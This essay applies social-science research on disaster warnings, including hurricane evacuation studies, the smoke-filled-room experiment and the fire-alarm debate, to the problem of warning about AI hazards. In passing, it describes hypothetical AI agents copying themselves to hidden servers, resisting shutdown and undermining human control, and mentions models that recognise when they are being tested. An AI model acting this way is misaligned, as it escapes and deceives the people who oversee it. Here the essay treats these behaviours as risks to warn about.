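# Why AI hazards lack the cues that drive warning response to natural disasters

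## How people decide whether to act on a disaster warning

A disaster warning tells people that a hazard such as a flood, a hurricane or a volcanic eruption threatens them, and usually what to do about it. Social scientists have studied how people respond to these warnings since the 1950s, and *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990) reviewed more than 200 studies. Most people in these studies did not act on the first message they heard. They phoned relatives, looked for a second source and watched what their neighbours were doing before deciding what to do.

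Governments and companies must now decide how to warn about severe harm from artificial intelligence (AI), but people lack much of what they would normally check such a warning against. To judge how far findings from earlier disasters apply to AI, we need to know what each element of the warning process does in an ordinary disaster. The Protective Action Decision Model (PADM) describes this process in a flow chart that runs from a sign of danger to a protective action, which is something a person or organization does to avoid or reduce harm, such as leaving or sheltering. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) revised the model using studies of hurricanes, floods, earthquakes, eruptions and chemical releases.

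### One household and a hurricane

Suppose a hurricane is two days away from a family who live a few streets from the sea on the Texas coast. They may notice an environmental cue, which is a sight, smell or sound that signals the onset of a threat, such as heavy surf or a darkening sky. They may notice a social cue, which is other people's visible behaviour taken as a sign of whether there is danger, such as neighbours loading suitcases into a car. Or they may get a warning, which is a message about the threat that a source sends through a channel to those at risk. For example, the mayor (the source) might warn them over local radio (the channel).

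Some hazards are much easier to sense than others. A tornado has a funnel cloud and a roar that survivors often compare to a freight train. The only sign of an approaching tsunami may be the sea retreating, which people easily misread. Lindell and Perry point out that ionising radiation gives no sensory cues.

A warning can influence people only if they receive it (exposure), heed it (attention) and understand it (comprehension). Warnings fail at each of these steps. When a tornado threatened Saragosa, Texas, residents who routinely listened to Spanish-language radio missed the warnings broadcast on an English-language station. A bulletin that gives a storm's Saffir-Simpson category is little use to a listener who doesn't know the scale. People can interpret even plain words very differently. Mileti and Sorensen describe how one person hears a flood warning and imagines a high wall of water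 while another imagines ankle-deep runoff, and how some people take a 50% chance to mean near certainty while others take it to mean unlikely.

If the couple hear the mayor's warning, pay attention to it and understand it, their response depends on three sets of beliefs that Lindell and Perry call core perceptions.

One judgment people make is about the threat, and it depends mostly on how they expect to be affected personally: whether the surge will flood their house, whether anyone in their family will get hurt, and whether they will still have power and a job next week. In a study of evacuation during Hurricane Ike, people's expectations of flooding, wind damage and casualties directly affected whether they left. Living near the coast and having been through earlier hurricanes also mattered, partly because both shaped what people expected from the storm.

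The couple also have beliefs about protective actions, such as whether leaving would keep them safe and how much money, time, effort and help from others it would take. Lindell and Perry give these beliefs as much weight as fear of the hazard, because psychologists have found that a person's attitude to an act predicts behaviour better than their attitude to the thing the act is about. A family that dreads the hurricane may still stay home because they expect to be stuck in traffic when it arrives. In studies of precautions, people who believe a precaution works are more likely to adopt it, but the resources it requires have shown only small and statistically insignificant effects. Lindell and Perry suspect that this is because the precautions studied mostly required few resources.

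The remaining perceptions are of stakeholders, meaning everyone involved, including the mayor, forecasters, news media, employers and other households. The couple judge who is knowledgeable, who tells the whole truth, and who is responsible for protecting them. Early research traced low rates of earthquake preparation to residents' belief that the federal government was most responsible for coping with earthquakes.

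Once they have formed these perceptions, the couple must answer five questions. Is the threat real? Do we need to take protective action? What could we do? Which option is best? Do we need to act now?

People routinely resist believing that a threat is real and try to go on seeing their surroundings as normal despite evidence against it. Social cues help the couple both to believe the threat and to find options, since neighbours packing a car show that someone takes the storm seriously and that leaving is possible. Choosing between options should leave the couple with a plan, which for an evacuation includes at least a destination, a route and a means of transport. They then have to decide when to go. Many families delay until the danger clearly justifies leaving, because it costs money and disrupts their week. Many hurricane evacuees wait until the last minute, when bad weather and heavy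 traffic slow the roads, and the storm may overtake them on the way.

People who decide to leave may still be delayed or find that they can't. One parent may have the family's only car at work, a relative may be unable to travel, or there may be no safe place to go. Families separated during the day rarely evacuate until they have found each other or agreed where to meet, so parents will usually fetch their children from school first. They may also not want to leave without a pet.

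Meanwhile, new information keeps arriving. The forecast track shifts, or the family opposite unpacks the car, and the couple return to questions they thought they had answered. Lindell and Perry model this as a feedback loop from behaviour to cues and warnings. They also acknowledge that few people take every step in order. A highly credible source, or one with the power to compel, can get people to evacuate without giving them a reason.

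### Why people wait, and why they seldom panic

Milling is the time people spend checking a warning with others before they act. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a review of research on public alerts in the United States, reports that milling occurs regardless of the type of hazard, the technology that delivers the warning or who issues it.

The PADM attributes this to ambiguity. A person needs a clear yes or no to each of the five questions before moving on to the next. If an answer is unclear, the person works out what information would settle it, where to get it and whether it is needed right away, and then looks for it. If the message is only "evacuate", the couple must find out why, which streets it covers, where to go and by when, and each missing detail can take another phone call. In an experiment that the National Academies describe, researchers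 showed people mock phone alerts of 90 characters and mock tweets of 140. The most common first reaction was confusion and fear, together with a wish to know more, and most participants could not tell whether the hazard would affect them.

People can keep searching for information until they have no time left to act, and having time to spare makes this worse. While they believe they have more time than they need to get away, they look for information and board up windows. For tornadoes, the best lead time appears to be between fifteen minutes and a little over thirty. With much more notice, people are less likely to follow the advice promptly. People also act faster as a hurricane's expected time of impact approaches.

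Milling delays a response but also makes it more likely, because checking helps people understand a warning, believe it and see that it applies to them. Mileti and Sorensen found that people who receive warnings suffer from too little information far more often than from too much, particularly when the event is rare or unfamiliar. Lindell and Perry knew of no research that had measured how long the thinking part takes.

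The same model covers slower decisions, such as whether to insure a house against floods or bolt it to its foundations, where the delay can last for years. An earthquake prediction may be no more specific than a 67% chance of a damaging quake within three decades, which gives a household no date to work towards. People in this position stop actively searching for information and just check the news occasionally. With earthquakes, they tend to continue this way until one strikes.

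Field studies give officials little reason to fear that a frank warning will set off a stampede, though they often do. Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, write that panic happens only when people are shut in a room with an immediate and obvious source of death and the way out plainly will not let everyone through in time. Hardly any real emergencies meet these conditions. What reporters and officials call panic is usually stress, and people under stress can still behave sensibly. Lindell and Perry argue that when people do respond badly, the cause is more often inadequate information than faulty reasoning. The belief in panic is itself harmful, because officials who hold it tend to delay or water down the information that people are looking for.

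### Findings about the message

Research on warnings agrees fairly well about what makes them effective. Mileti and Sorensen found that nobody is credible to everyone, so warnings work best when they come from a mixed panel of officials, scientists and other experts. The National Academies conclude that people respond better to a message that covers the hazard and its consequences, the place, the time, what to do and who sent it. Inconsistent messages confuse people about what to do, why and when. People act sooner when a warning is repeated often, especially over several channels.

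These results come from a large but uneven body of work. Most of the studies that Mileti and Sorensen reviewed relied on simple correlations, often from a single disaster. Tests of how the PADM's variables affect one another have only partly supported it. Under the model, for example, trust in a source changes behaviour by changing how people see the risk, but in the few studies that tested such chains, the intermediate step accounted for only part of the effect. Researchers have also been better at predicting whether households will evacuate than when. After decades of research, Lindell and Perry still wrote that it was not entirely clear what moves people to protect themselves.

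Mileti and Peek are more confident that the principles of warning response stay constant across hazards as different as floods, earthquakes, tornadoes, explosions and toxic chemicals. If this is true without qualification, the findings should apply to AI with only the details changed. But every hazard on their list strikes a particular place and has struck before, so the principles may not extend to AI.

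### AI hazards and the people who would receive the warning

An AI hazard is severe harm from a capable AI system acting outside its developers' control, or from people misusing one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes loss of control as a situation in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. People may have ceded control passively, or the systems may have actively undermined it. For example, an AI agent with access to cloud computing might copy itself to servers its operators do not know about and keep running after they try to shut it down. In a case of misuse, a person without laboratory training might make a biological weapon with a model's help. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to the models they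 released in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would give novices meaningful help in making such weapons.

AI hazards differ from the hurricane in four ways:

- They give few visible signs and have almost no history.
- Experts disagree about them.
- The companies creating the risk hold much of the evidence and profit from the technology.
- A capable system might react to the warning itself.

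Timing is also a difficulty. Bengio and colleagues say the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk of loss of control all remain uncertain, so an early warning of it would resemble the thirty-year earthquake prediction more than the mayor's bulletin.

A warning about AI often goes to a government or a company, so the couple on the Texas coast may also be the wrong recipients to picture. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) recommends actions before and during such an incident for governments, AI developers and researchers, but none for households. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for policymakers, the AI industry and safety researchers, proposes a scale of warning levels adapted from the methods of intelligence agencies. The scale runs from level 0, normal operation,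 to level 5, at which control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures no longer work.

For such recipients, protective action might mean restricting an AI system's permissions or keeping it out of power grids and financial systems. These steps can be expensive, and Bengio and colleagues expect the cost to pressure companies to skimp on them. The household studies found that cost had little effect, but they are a poor guide here because they looked mainly at cheap precautions.

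There is much less evidence on how organisations respond to warnings than on how households do. In 1990 Mileti and Sorensen counted about 200 publications on the public's response, but only a few analytical case studies and some three to four dozen anecdotal histories of the organisations involved in issuing warnings. Most of these studies and histories concern officials deciding whether to pass a warning on, rather than people deciding whether to protect themselves. Like the public, though, officials must first judge whether the threat is real and whether there is time to act.

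Officials also weigh concerns that rarely affect a family's decision. At Mount St. Helens, they shifted the evacuation boundaries to split the cost of roadblocks between two counties and to keep businesses in the area accessible. When scientists at the California Institute of Technology predicted an earthquake for the San Diego region, the state issued no warning, partly because of confusion about who would be liable. As Hurricane Alicia approached in 1983, officials in Galveston did not order an evacuation because they thought there was too little time for everyone to leave. The governor of Texas had been in touch with the mayor about evacuating, and Mileti and Sorensen suggest that the mayor's early decision against it may have been partly a reaction to the state's position.

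## What visible danger and other people's reactions add to a warning

When officials in Galveston decided not to order an evacuation in 1983, households could still look at the sea and at what their neighbours were doing. Most people in the path of a hurricane have an official warning as well as these cues, so researchers can compare how closely each is associated with the decision to leave.

### What hurricane studies found

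The meta-analysis *Who Leaves and Who Stays* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016) pooled the results of 38 studies of what people did when a real hurricane approached and 11 studies of what people said they would do in an imaginary one. Official warnings, visible storm conditions, other people's behaviour and the expectation of severe personal harm all had consistent effects on whether households left, as did living in a mobile home or in an area at risk. Demographic traits had weaker effects.

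*Households' Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita* (Huang, 2014) gives detailed figures from an earlier version of the analysis, which drew on 35 studies of real evacuations. Each figure is an average correlation between a factor and leaving, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the factor perfectly predicts who leaves. By convention, a correlation of .1 is small, .3 is medium and .5 is large.

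| Factor | Studies | Average correlation with leaving | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official warning | 16 | .36 | .31 to .42 |
| Seeing peers leave | 8 | .32 | .24 to .40 |
| Expecting deaths or injuries in the household | 6 | .22 | .11 to .32 |
| Expecting storm surge damage | 5 | .22 | .11 to .32 |
| Seeing businesses close | 2 | .20 | .12 to .28 |
| Seeing storm conditions | 2 | .17 | .09 to .25 |
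| Expecting wind damage | 8 | .14 | .05 to .22 |
| Expecting flood damage | 11 | .13 | .05 to .22 |
| Perceived intensity of the hurricane | 8 | .07 | .02 to .12 |

If half of all households received an official warning and half of all households left, a correlation of .36 would mean that 68% of the warned households left, compared with 32% of the others. On the same assumptions, 66% of households that saw their peers leave would have left too, compared with 34% of those that did not. Seeing peers leave is therefore about as closely tied to leaving as receiving an official warning, and the two confidence intervals overlap too much to rank them. Visible storm conditions have a weaker link to leaving, but that figure rests on two studies with a total of 1,069 respondents, and Huang's rule was to draw firm conclusions only from six or more studies.

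Seeing what other people do seems to affect the decision to leave more than asking them does. Reliance on friends and relatives for information had a correlation of only .11 with leaving, about a third of the figure for seeing them go. Part of the gap may come from what was said, since people can rely heavily on relatives who tell them there is nothing to worry about. But a family that packs the car and drives inland also goes to some trouble to act on its belief, which makes the belief more convincing to anyone watching.

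We can't tell from these correlations how many people left because of a warning or a cue. Officials tend to warn people near the coast, who have more reason to leave anyway, and two neighbours may both go because they have seen the same forecast. The averages also mix simple correlations with estimates from statistical models that control for other factors. For official warnings, the simple correlations average .25, well below the .36 for all the studies. Huang's own surveys after Katrina and Rita help a little, because official warnings still correlated with leaving after he controlled for what people expected the storm to do to them. He suggests that some people follow an official warning without first working out what it means for their own household.

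People are also poor judges of what would make them act. In studies of imaginary hurricanes, the storm's intensity correlated .31 with the intention to leave, more than four times the figure for real storms, although only two such studies measured it. Official warnings correlated .15, less than half the figure for real storms. The published meta-analysis found similar effects in real and imaginary hurricanes for 10 of the 17 factors it compared. Research on how people would respond to a warning of severe harm from AI has to rely largely on imagined cases. If the hurricane pattern carries over, such research will overestimate the effect of how frightening the danger sounds and underestimate the effect of who tells people to act.

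*Factors Associated with Hurricane Evacuation* (2021), a later meta-analysis of 36 studies published between 1999 and 2018, again linked evacuation to perceived risk and to living in a mobile home. It also found that Hispanic residents' decisions differed from other residents', depending on the region, whereas Huang's average effect for Hispanic ethnicity was zero. Findings about which groups evacuate are less consistent than findings about what people see and expect.

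### How a cue helps someone decide

People can use a visible sign of danger to check a warning without relying on whoever issued it. A resident who distrusts the mayor can look at the surf. In Huang's surveys, environmental cues shaped what people expected from the storm in much the same way as National Weather Service information relayed by officials and the news. Huang takes this to mean that households used what they observed to put the forecast in context.

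A cue can also show that the danger has arrived. If a forecast gives a coastal town a one in three chance of a hurricane within two days, residents still have plenty of time to make another phone call before acting. When they see water in the street, they can tell that they need to act now.

Finally, a visible cue creates what economists and philosophers call common knowledge: everyone in the same place can see it, everyone knows that the others can see it, and so on. A family loading its car under a black sky doesn't have to explain itself to the neighbors. A private phone call from a cousin at the weather office may be better evidence than the sky, but the neighbors don't hear it.

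A funnel cloud adds to a warning in all these ways. Hardly anything else looks like one, it is close by the time people can see it, and neighbors can watch it together.

The sea drawing back before a tsunami is just as public and may leave only minutes to escape, but it confirms the danger only to people who know what it means. A visitor might walk out over the wet sand to look at the stranded fish. If someone who knows the sign runs uphill shouting, the others on the beach get a social cue that is much easier to understand than the water.

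Radiation is invisible, so people living near the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979 could not tell for themselves whether any had reached them. A dosimeter, which measures radiation exposure, can partly make up for this by confirming a warning and showing that radiation is present. But this works only for the person holding it, and only if they know which readings are dangerous.

### Evaluations as instruments

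An AI hazard, like radiation and unlike a tornado, is hard to see. If an AI agent copied itself to servers its operators didn't know about, nobody walking past the building that housed them would notice anything. People see a lot of AI in daily life, but mostly as a product that works. Someone who uses a chatbot every day learns that it is capable and usually helpful, but learns little about what the same model would do with access to thousands of computers and nobody checking its work.

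The nearest thing to a dosimeter for AI is an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. METR, a nonprofit that runs such tests, measures each model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It estimated that time horizons on its tasks, which mostly involve software, double about every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase them tenfold in a year.

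An official who hears a warning that AI agents could soon escape their developers' control can use this time-horizon result to check only part of it. An agent would need to carry out long technical jobs to copy itself to new servers and keep running there, and the result confirms that current models can do many such jobs. It doesn't show whether a model would try to copy itself without instructions, or whether the safeguards around it would hold. A time horizon measures only one of the things a disaster would require, whereas the heavy surf before a hurricane is caused by the storm itself.

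The result helps even less with timing. METR can show that the trend is steep, but nobody knows of a time horizon at which loss of control begins. If the current rate continued, a 27-hour time horizon would grow to about 270 hours in a year, or nearly seven working weeks. An official could treat either figure, or neither, as the signal to act. Dosimeter users can compare their readings with exposure limits based on decades of data about people who received known doses, but no comparable record exists for AI.

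Tests of AI can also become less accurate as models become more capable. METR found that models usually matched or beat the skilled humans it tested on coding and optimisation tasks, and that they were also improving on work that is hard to score. Testers therefore need longer and harder tasks each time, and there may be no reliable way to score some of the most important abilities. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, a problem that does not arise when measuring wind speed.

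The greatest weakness of evaluations as warnings is that people don't all see them at once. METR publishes its results openly, but few people outside the field read them, and the central number is easy to misunderstand. A model rated at "27 hours" fails half of its attempts at tasks of that length and might finish them in far less time, but a reader could think it works unsupervised for more than a day. Readers also can't check the number against a visible danger, whereas people confused by a hurricane's Saffir-Simpson category can look at the weather outside.

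### The outages of November 2026

Some events that might involve AI are visible to everyone. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technology outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) that the cluster drew attention to AI. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack, and Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI.

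The outages were about as hard to miss as a storm. Passengers stuck in an airport knew that something had failed, and they could see thousands of others in the same position. But the outages could not confirm a warning about AI, because to passengers an ordinary fault looks the same as a failure caused by AI.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a security official believes there is a 1 in 1,000 chance in any given week that an AI system is attacking computer networks. Suppose also that an attack would certainly produce a cluster of outages like this one, and that ordinary faults produce such a cluster about once a year. After seeing the cluster, the official should raise the estimated chance of an attack from 0.1% to about 5%. That is a good reason to investigate, but ordinary faults would still be the explanation 19 times out of 20. A funnel cloud is much more convincing because harmless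 weather hardly ever produces one.

AI also contributed indirectly, because organisations were rushing to patch software flaws that AI had found, and patches can themselves cause failures. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching. Anyone who asked whether AI caused the outages would therefore have been told "no" for Microsoft and "indirectly" for the NSA, and neither answer helps much in deciding whether a threat is real.

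An untrained observer can't understand what the outages mean, just as they can't understand what the retreating sea means. But a person who knows the sign can recognise a retreating sea at a glance and start running, while a network engineer in the same airport would have had to wait for an investigation, like everyone else, to learn what the outages meant.

### A room filling with smoke

When a sign is ambiguous, people look at one another. *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968) tested how this affects their response to possible danger. Male students at Columbia University filled in a questionnaire in a small room while the researchers pumped white artificial smoke through a wall vent. The students had six minutes from first noticing the smoke to report it.

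Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Of the 24 students who sat alone, 18 reported the smoke. Ten others each sat with two actors who had been told to ignore it, and only one of the ten reported it. The other nine kept working on the questionnaire, coughing and waving the smoke away. In five of eight groups of three students with no actors, nobody reported the smoke.

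Students who were alone stayed silent one time in four. If students in groups of three had each behaved as they would alone, all three would have stayed silent in only one group in 64. About 98% of the groups would then have raised the alarm, compared with the 38% that did.

Being with others affected how quickly the students noticed the smoke, as well as what they did. Half of those who were alone noticed it within five seconds, while in groups the first person to notice typically took 20 seconds. Latané and Darley attributed the delay to people keeping their eyes on their own work to avoid staring.

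Afterwards, the students who had stayed put said they had decided there was no fire, rather than that they had been too embarrassed to leave. Many thought the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two students from different groups suggested it was a truth gas meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the others in the room. On Latané and Darley's account, the students were all looking to one another to find out what the smoke meant, and because the others seemed calm, each concluded that it was harmless.

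A hesitant family thus takes its cue from the neighbours, leaving if they are packing and staying if they are mowing their lawns.

Harmless smoke in a waiting room is quite different from a disaster. Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues (2006), in *The unresponsive bystander*, pointed out that most research on bystanders had used emergencies without danger or violence, so the effect may be different when the danger is obvious. Stalder, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin-Whitewater, reanalysed earlier studies of people in need of help and distinguished each bystander's likelihood of helping from the victim's likelihood of getting help from anyone. Each bystander may be less likely to act in a group, even if the victim is more likely to be helped. When bystanders had little means of communicating with one another, victims were more likely to get help from a group than from one person,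 and their chances rose with the size of the group. When bystanders could communicate fully, the size of the group made no difference.

The people best placed to notice signs of danger from AI work at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Their colleagues carry on as usual, and their managers can see that rival companies are still training larger models. Outsiders can reasonably suppose that the experts would stop if they saw real danger. Each of these observers may be reassured by people who are no better informed.

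The protective actions that might correct this impression are hard to see. A company that restricts an AI agent's permissions does so inside its own systems, and a ministry that keeps a model out of the power grid may never announce it, but companies publicize their product launches as widely as they can. An official looking for social cues about AI will therefore see far more people carrying on as usual than taking precautions, even if many are taking precautions. Stalder's result suggests a partial remedy. Several evaluators could examine a model separately and write down their judgments before any of them learns what the others think.

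### Whether AI can have a fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the smoke experiment in 2017 to argue that people should not wait for a clear sign before working on the dangers of AI. He observed that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. Yet people walk out when an alarm rings and hesitate when they see smoke. In his view, the alarm creates common knowledge that leaving is socially acceptable, so nobody who walks out has to worry about looking foolish.

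He thinks there will never be an alarm of this kind for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across subjects as broadly as people can. He expects any sign that AGI is close to be open to dispute.

Even the people who make a breakthrough often fail to foresee it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but three years later he supervised one. Researchers further from the leading project know even less, so AGI would seem equally remote to them whether it was decades away or nearly finished.

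People also tend to reinterpret a milestone once a machine has reached it. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, many observers concluded that chess required less general intelligence than they had thought, and they could conclude the same about any later achievement.

Yudkowsky also doubts that experts who confidently predict long timescales are relying on a definite model. He once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were sure no one could do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He concludes that people who wait for certainty will keep feeling uncertain until it is too late, and that they should act despite their uncertainty.

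Grace (2021), in *Beyond fire alarms*, agrees with much of this but thinks Yudkowsky has misunderstood fire alarms, which are not very good at overcoming a group's paralysis. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment with a smoke alarm also sounding, a person who was alone jumped up to investigate, while people sitting with calm actors stayed in the room. In 1979, ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, all of them in the restaurant. According to Ed Galea, an evacuation expert, customers who had paid for their meals felt they had time to finish them, although they could see smoke and hear the alarm.

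Grace thinks that when fire alarms do work, it is often for simpler reasons. They wake people who are asleep, and they make a noise that few people can bear to sit through. In a school or an office, they also mean that someone in charge expects everyone to leave. To a lesser extent, an alarm can help by giving a nervous person a reason to leave besides thinking they smell smoke.

Grace also questions whether embarrassment explains the smoke experiment. In an earlier study, Latané and Darley found that people who heard someone having a seizure in another room were less likely to help if they believed others could hear it too, even though those others could not see how they responded. Grace adds that people in a group find it hard to do almost anything unusual, including things unrelated to fear, such as wearing a cape or being the first to dance. She allows that a group might sometimes judge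 a risk better than a person alone.

On her account, people usually become concerned about a danger gradually. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person goes to look, and each person who takes the worry seriously makes it easier for the next to do so. One of her examples is the ozone layer. Small groups of scientists were already worried when the US National Academy of Sciences reported in 1976 that the evidence strongly supported ozone depletion, and national bans on the chemicals responsible followed. She could find no single moment when everyone recognised the danger together.

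Some of Grace's evidence is thin. She quotes people on Twitter who were ignoring fire alarms, but people who left when they heard one had little reason to post about it. The professor who ran the filmed experiment never wrote it up. Still, these examples are enough to show that an alarm does not reliably free people to act, contrary to a central claim in Yudkowsky's comparison.

Yudkowsky's prediction about AI itself has held up better. In under two years, models have gone from completing tasks of about an hour to completing tasks of more than a day, and experts still disagree about how likely a loss of control is. No single result has settled the question. METR's time horizons are the kind of evidence he expected, since they are striking and public but can be interpreted in more than one way.

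He was less convincing when he argued that people would remain about as uncertain until very near the end. The companies that added safeguards against biological misuse to their 2025 models did so on ambiguous evidence and without agreement across the field. That fits Grace's view that concern builds in steps.

Grace's account doesn't settle whether the steps will happen fast enough. Scientists had years to investigate the ozone layer while the damage built up slowly. A group that spends ten minutes discussing a strange smell will be fine if it comes from burning toast, but may not be if the curtains are on fire. Grace suspects that people will coordinate on AI too late.

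The most useful point in Grace's reply is that people build fire alarms. Somebody chose how much smoke should set off the detector, connected it to a siren and taught everyone in the building what the noise means. The person who writes an evacuation rule does so in advance and away from the danger, so nobody can accuse them of panicking. Yudkowsky's argument is about signs that AI progress might produce by itself, so it is a much weaker objection to a threshold that people set beforehand. Grace proposes choosing measurable benchmarks early, getting authorities to agree on what precautions each one requires, and then publicising how close AI is to reaching them.

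METR's time horizon could be one such benchmark, but someone would have to decide how many hours should trigger a response, because the data don't determine that threshold. Agreeing on the number in advance would make it harder to explain the result away afterwards, though developers and governments could still argue about whether a particular test had measured the time horizon properly.

They would also need someone with the authority to act on it. In another film Grace describes, people heard a fire alarm and sat waiting for instructions, some growing visibly more nervous. When a person in a safety vest told them to go, they went quickly. This is only a film, but it fits the hurricane studies, in which official warnings had the highest average correlation with leaving. Grace suggests that an AI company could give an employee a similar role, with the power to make colleagues set a project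 aside when its safety analysis warranted it.

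## How past disasters, near misses and false alarms change the response

People who hear an alarm also think about what happened after earlier ones. Some of what they know comes from personal experience, such as sitting out a hurricane in a boarded-up house. They can also draw on a collective record of storm tracks, flood maps and casualty figures, which for some hazards covers more than a century. A family that moved to the Texas coast last month has no experience of hurricanes, but the forecaster who warns them has studied the record, and so have the engineers who set the height of the sea wall.

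No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so the public has no experience of one, and experts have no record that would make up for this. Research on natural disasters only partly supports the idea that experience makes people act. The lack of a past AI catastrophe therefore doesn't show that people will ignore warnings about AI until one happens.

### What people learn from a hurricane

Lindell and Perry report that people's expectations of harm are related to how recent, frequent and intense their experience of a hazard has been. That experience can include damage or injury to relatives, friends and co-workers. But expecting harm is only part of deciding to leave. *Factors Affecting Hurricane Evacuation Intentions* (Lazo, Bostrom and colleagues, 2015) cites studies in which people who had been through a hurricane were more likely to evacuate than others, less likely, or no different. The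 results may differ partly because researchers have measured experience in many ways.

In May 2012, Lazo and colleagues surveyed 804 residents of the Miami and Houston-Galveston areas. People who had evacuated before were more inclined to do so again, but those who said past hurricanes had affected them severely were less inclined to obey an evacuation order. The link with severity was among the strongest in the analysis for Texas but was absent in Florida.

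Some of the Texans surveyed may have counted evacuation traffic among Hurricane Rita's effects, since people leaving the Houston area got stuck in gridlock as the storm approached in 2005. People can learn from a bad storm both that hurricanes are dangerous and that leaving is miserable, and these are separate beliefs in the PADM. Lazo and colleagues also suggest that some people had experienced only the weaker edge of a hurricane and thought they had been through the worst of it. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, and it measured only what people intended to do.

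Respondents also overestimated their risk, on average putting the chance of a major hurricane in their area in the next year at 47%. Based on past storms, the chance is about 5% to 7% for Miami and 4% for the Texas coast. Some people may have misunderstood the question, but either way, their estimates did not predict whether they intended to leave.

### Nine years after a flood

American homeowners decide each year whether to buy flood insurance, so their purchases show how long they keep a disaster in mind. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) tracked these purchases over 18 years that included 643 large regional floods. At least one flood hit 92% of the counties he studied. The federal government sets the price and doesn't raise it for homes that have flooded, so a jump in sales after a flood should mostly reflect a change in what homeowners expect.

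Gallagher found that the share of people with flood insurance rose by up to 9% in flooded communities and then fell steadily, with no detectable effect after nine years. A town with 1,000 policies would have gained up to about 90 and then lost them.

One more flood should not have changed people's minds this much, because most of these communities had decades of flood records and residents could find their own house on a detailed flood map. Gallagher concludes that homeowners either forgot earlier floods or had moved in since and considered only the years they had lived there. Insurance sales fell back faster in places with growing populations, which suggests that newcomers were part of the reason.

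People can make fuller use of past events when the record is short. In an earlier study of a cancer cluster, people revised their beliefs in a way consistent with using all the available information. Gallagher (2014) points out that those cases all occurred within three years, whereas a town's floods are spread over several decades.

Homeowners also reacted to floods they had only seen on television. In communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, insurance take-up rose by about a third as much as in the flooded communities, and the effect lasted six years. Within a market, the response did not depend on how far away the flood was or whether the flooded town had a similar history of flooding, although a flood in a similar town should be better evidence of the viewer's own risk.

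If people reacted to AI in the same way, the first serious disaster would alarm many who were not harmed by it, and governments would have a few years to make use of that concern. But it would come too late for a government that needs to act before the first disaster. The flood maps also show that a good record of past disasters does not by itself make people take precautions. Such a record is mainly useful to the people who set building rules, insurance prices and warning thresholds, and they have no equivalent record for AI.

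### Learning about rare events

Lack of experience can make people worry too little or too much, depending on how they learn about a danger. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa a series of gambles for small sums. Half read a description of each gamble with its exact probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before choosing one to play for real.

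In one gamble, students chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the description, 36% took the risk, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Students acted as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were after reading about them, and less likely after learning from experience.

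Much of the difference came from how little the second group sampled. They typically pressed each button about seven times, which leaves a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs one time in ten. Across the problems, 78% of the students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability predicts.

The same thing happens to people who live with a rare hazard. A house at the edge of a 100-year flood plain has a 1% chance of flooding in any year, so someone who lives there for 20 years has an 82% chance of never seeing a flood. Most residents will conclude from experience that the house is safe, because only a few will have seen it flood.

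Hertwig and colleagues use this to explain why doctors and parents may disagree about a vaccine. A parent reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards, while a doctor remembers vaccinating many children with hardly any trouble. People who use AI every day are in a similar position to the doctor. After thousands of uneventful conversations with a chatbot, they may come to believe that a catastrophe is impossible. An official who has only read an estimate of the risk may give that risk too much weight.

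But the students who read descriptions knew that the probabilities were correct, whereas an official who reads an estimate of AI risk knows that other experts reject it, and might ignore it. Long experience doesn't always reassure people, since some of the gravest warnings of 2026 came from employees of AI companies, who see more of the technology than almost anyone. So we can't say in general that inexperience will weaken the response to a warning about AI.

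### Close calls

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, define a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but, by luck, did not. For example, a hurricane may turn away at the last moment, or a line of trees may happen to stop a mudslide before it reaches a house.

Dillon and colleagues asked people to make choices in imaginary situations, some of which included an earlier near miss. People who had escaped a flood by luck in their scenario chose less flood insurance than those with no such history, and some chose none. Those who had escaped a hurricane were less willing to evacuate when another threatened. According to a summary on the press-release service Newswise, participants did this despite having information that pointed to a high risk, and professional risk experts made the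 same mistake as the general public.

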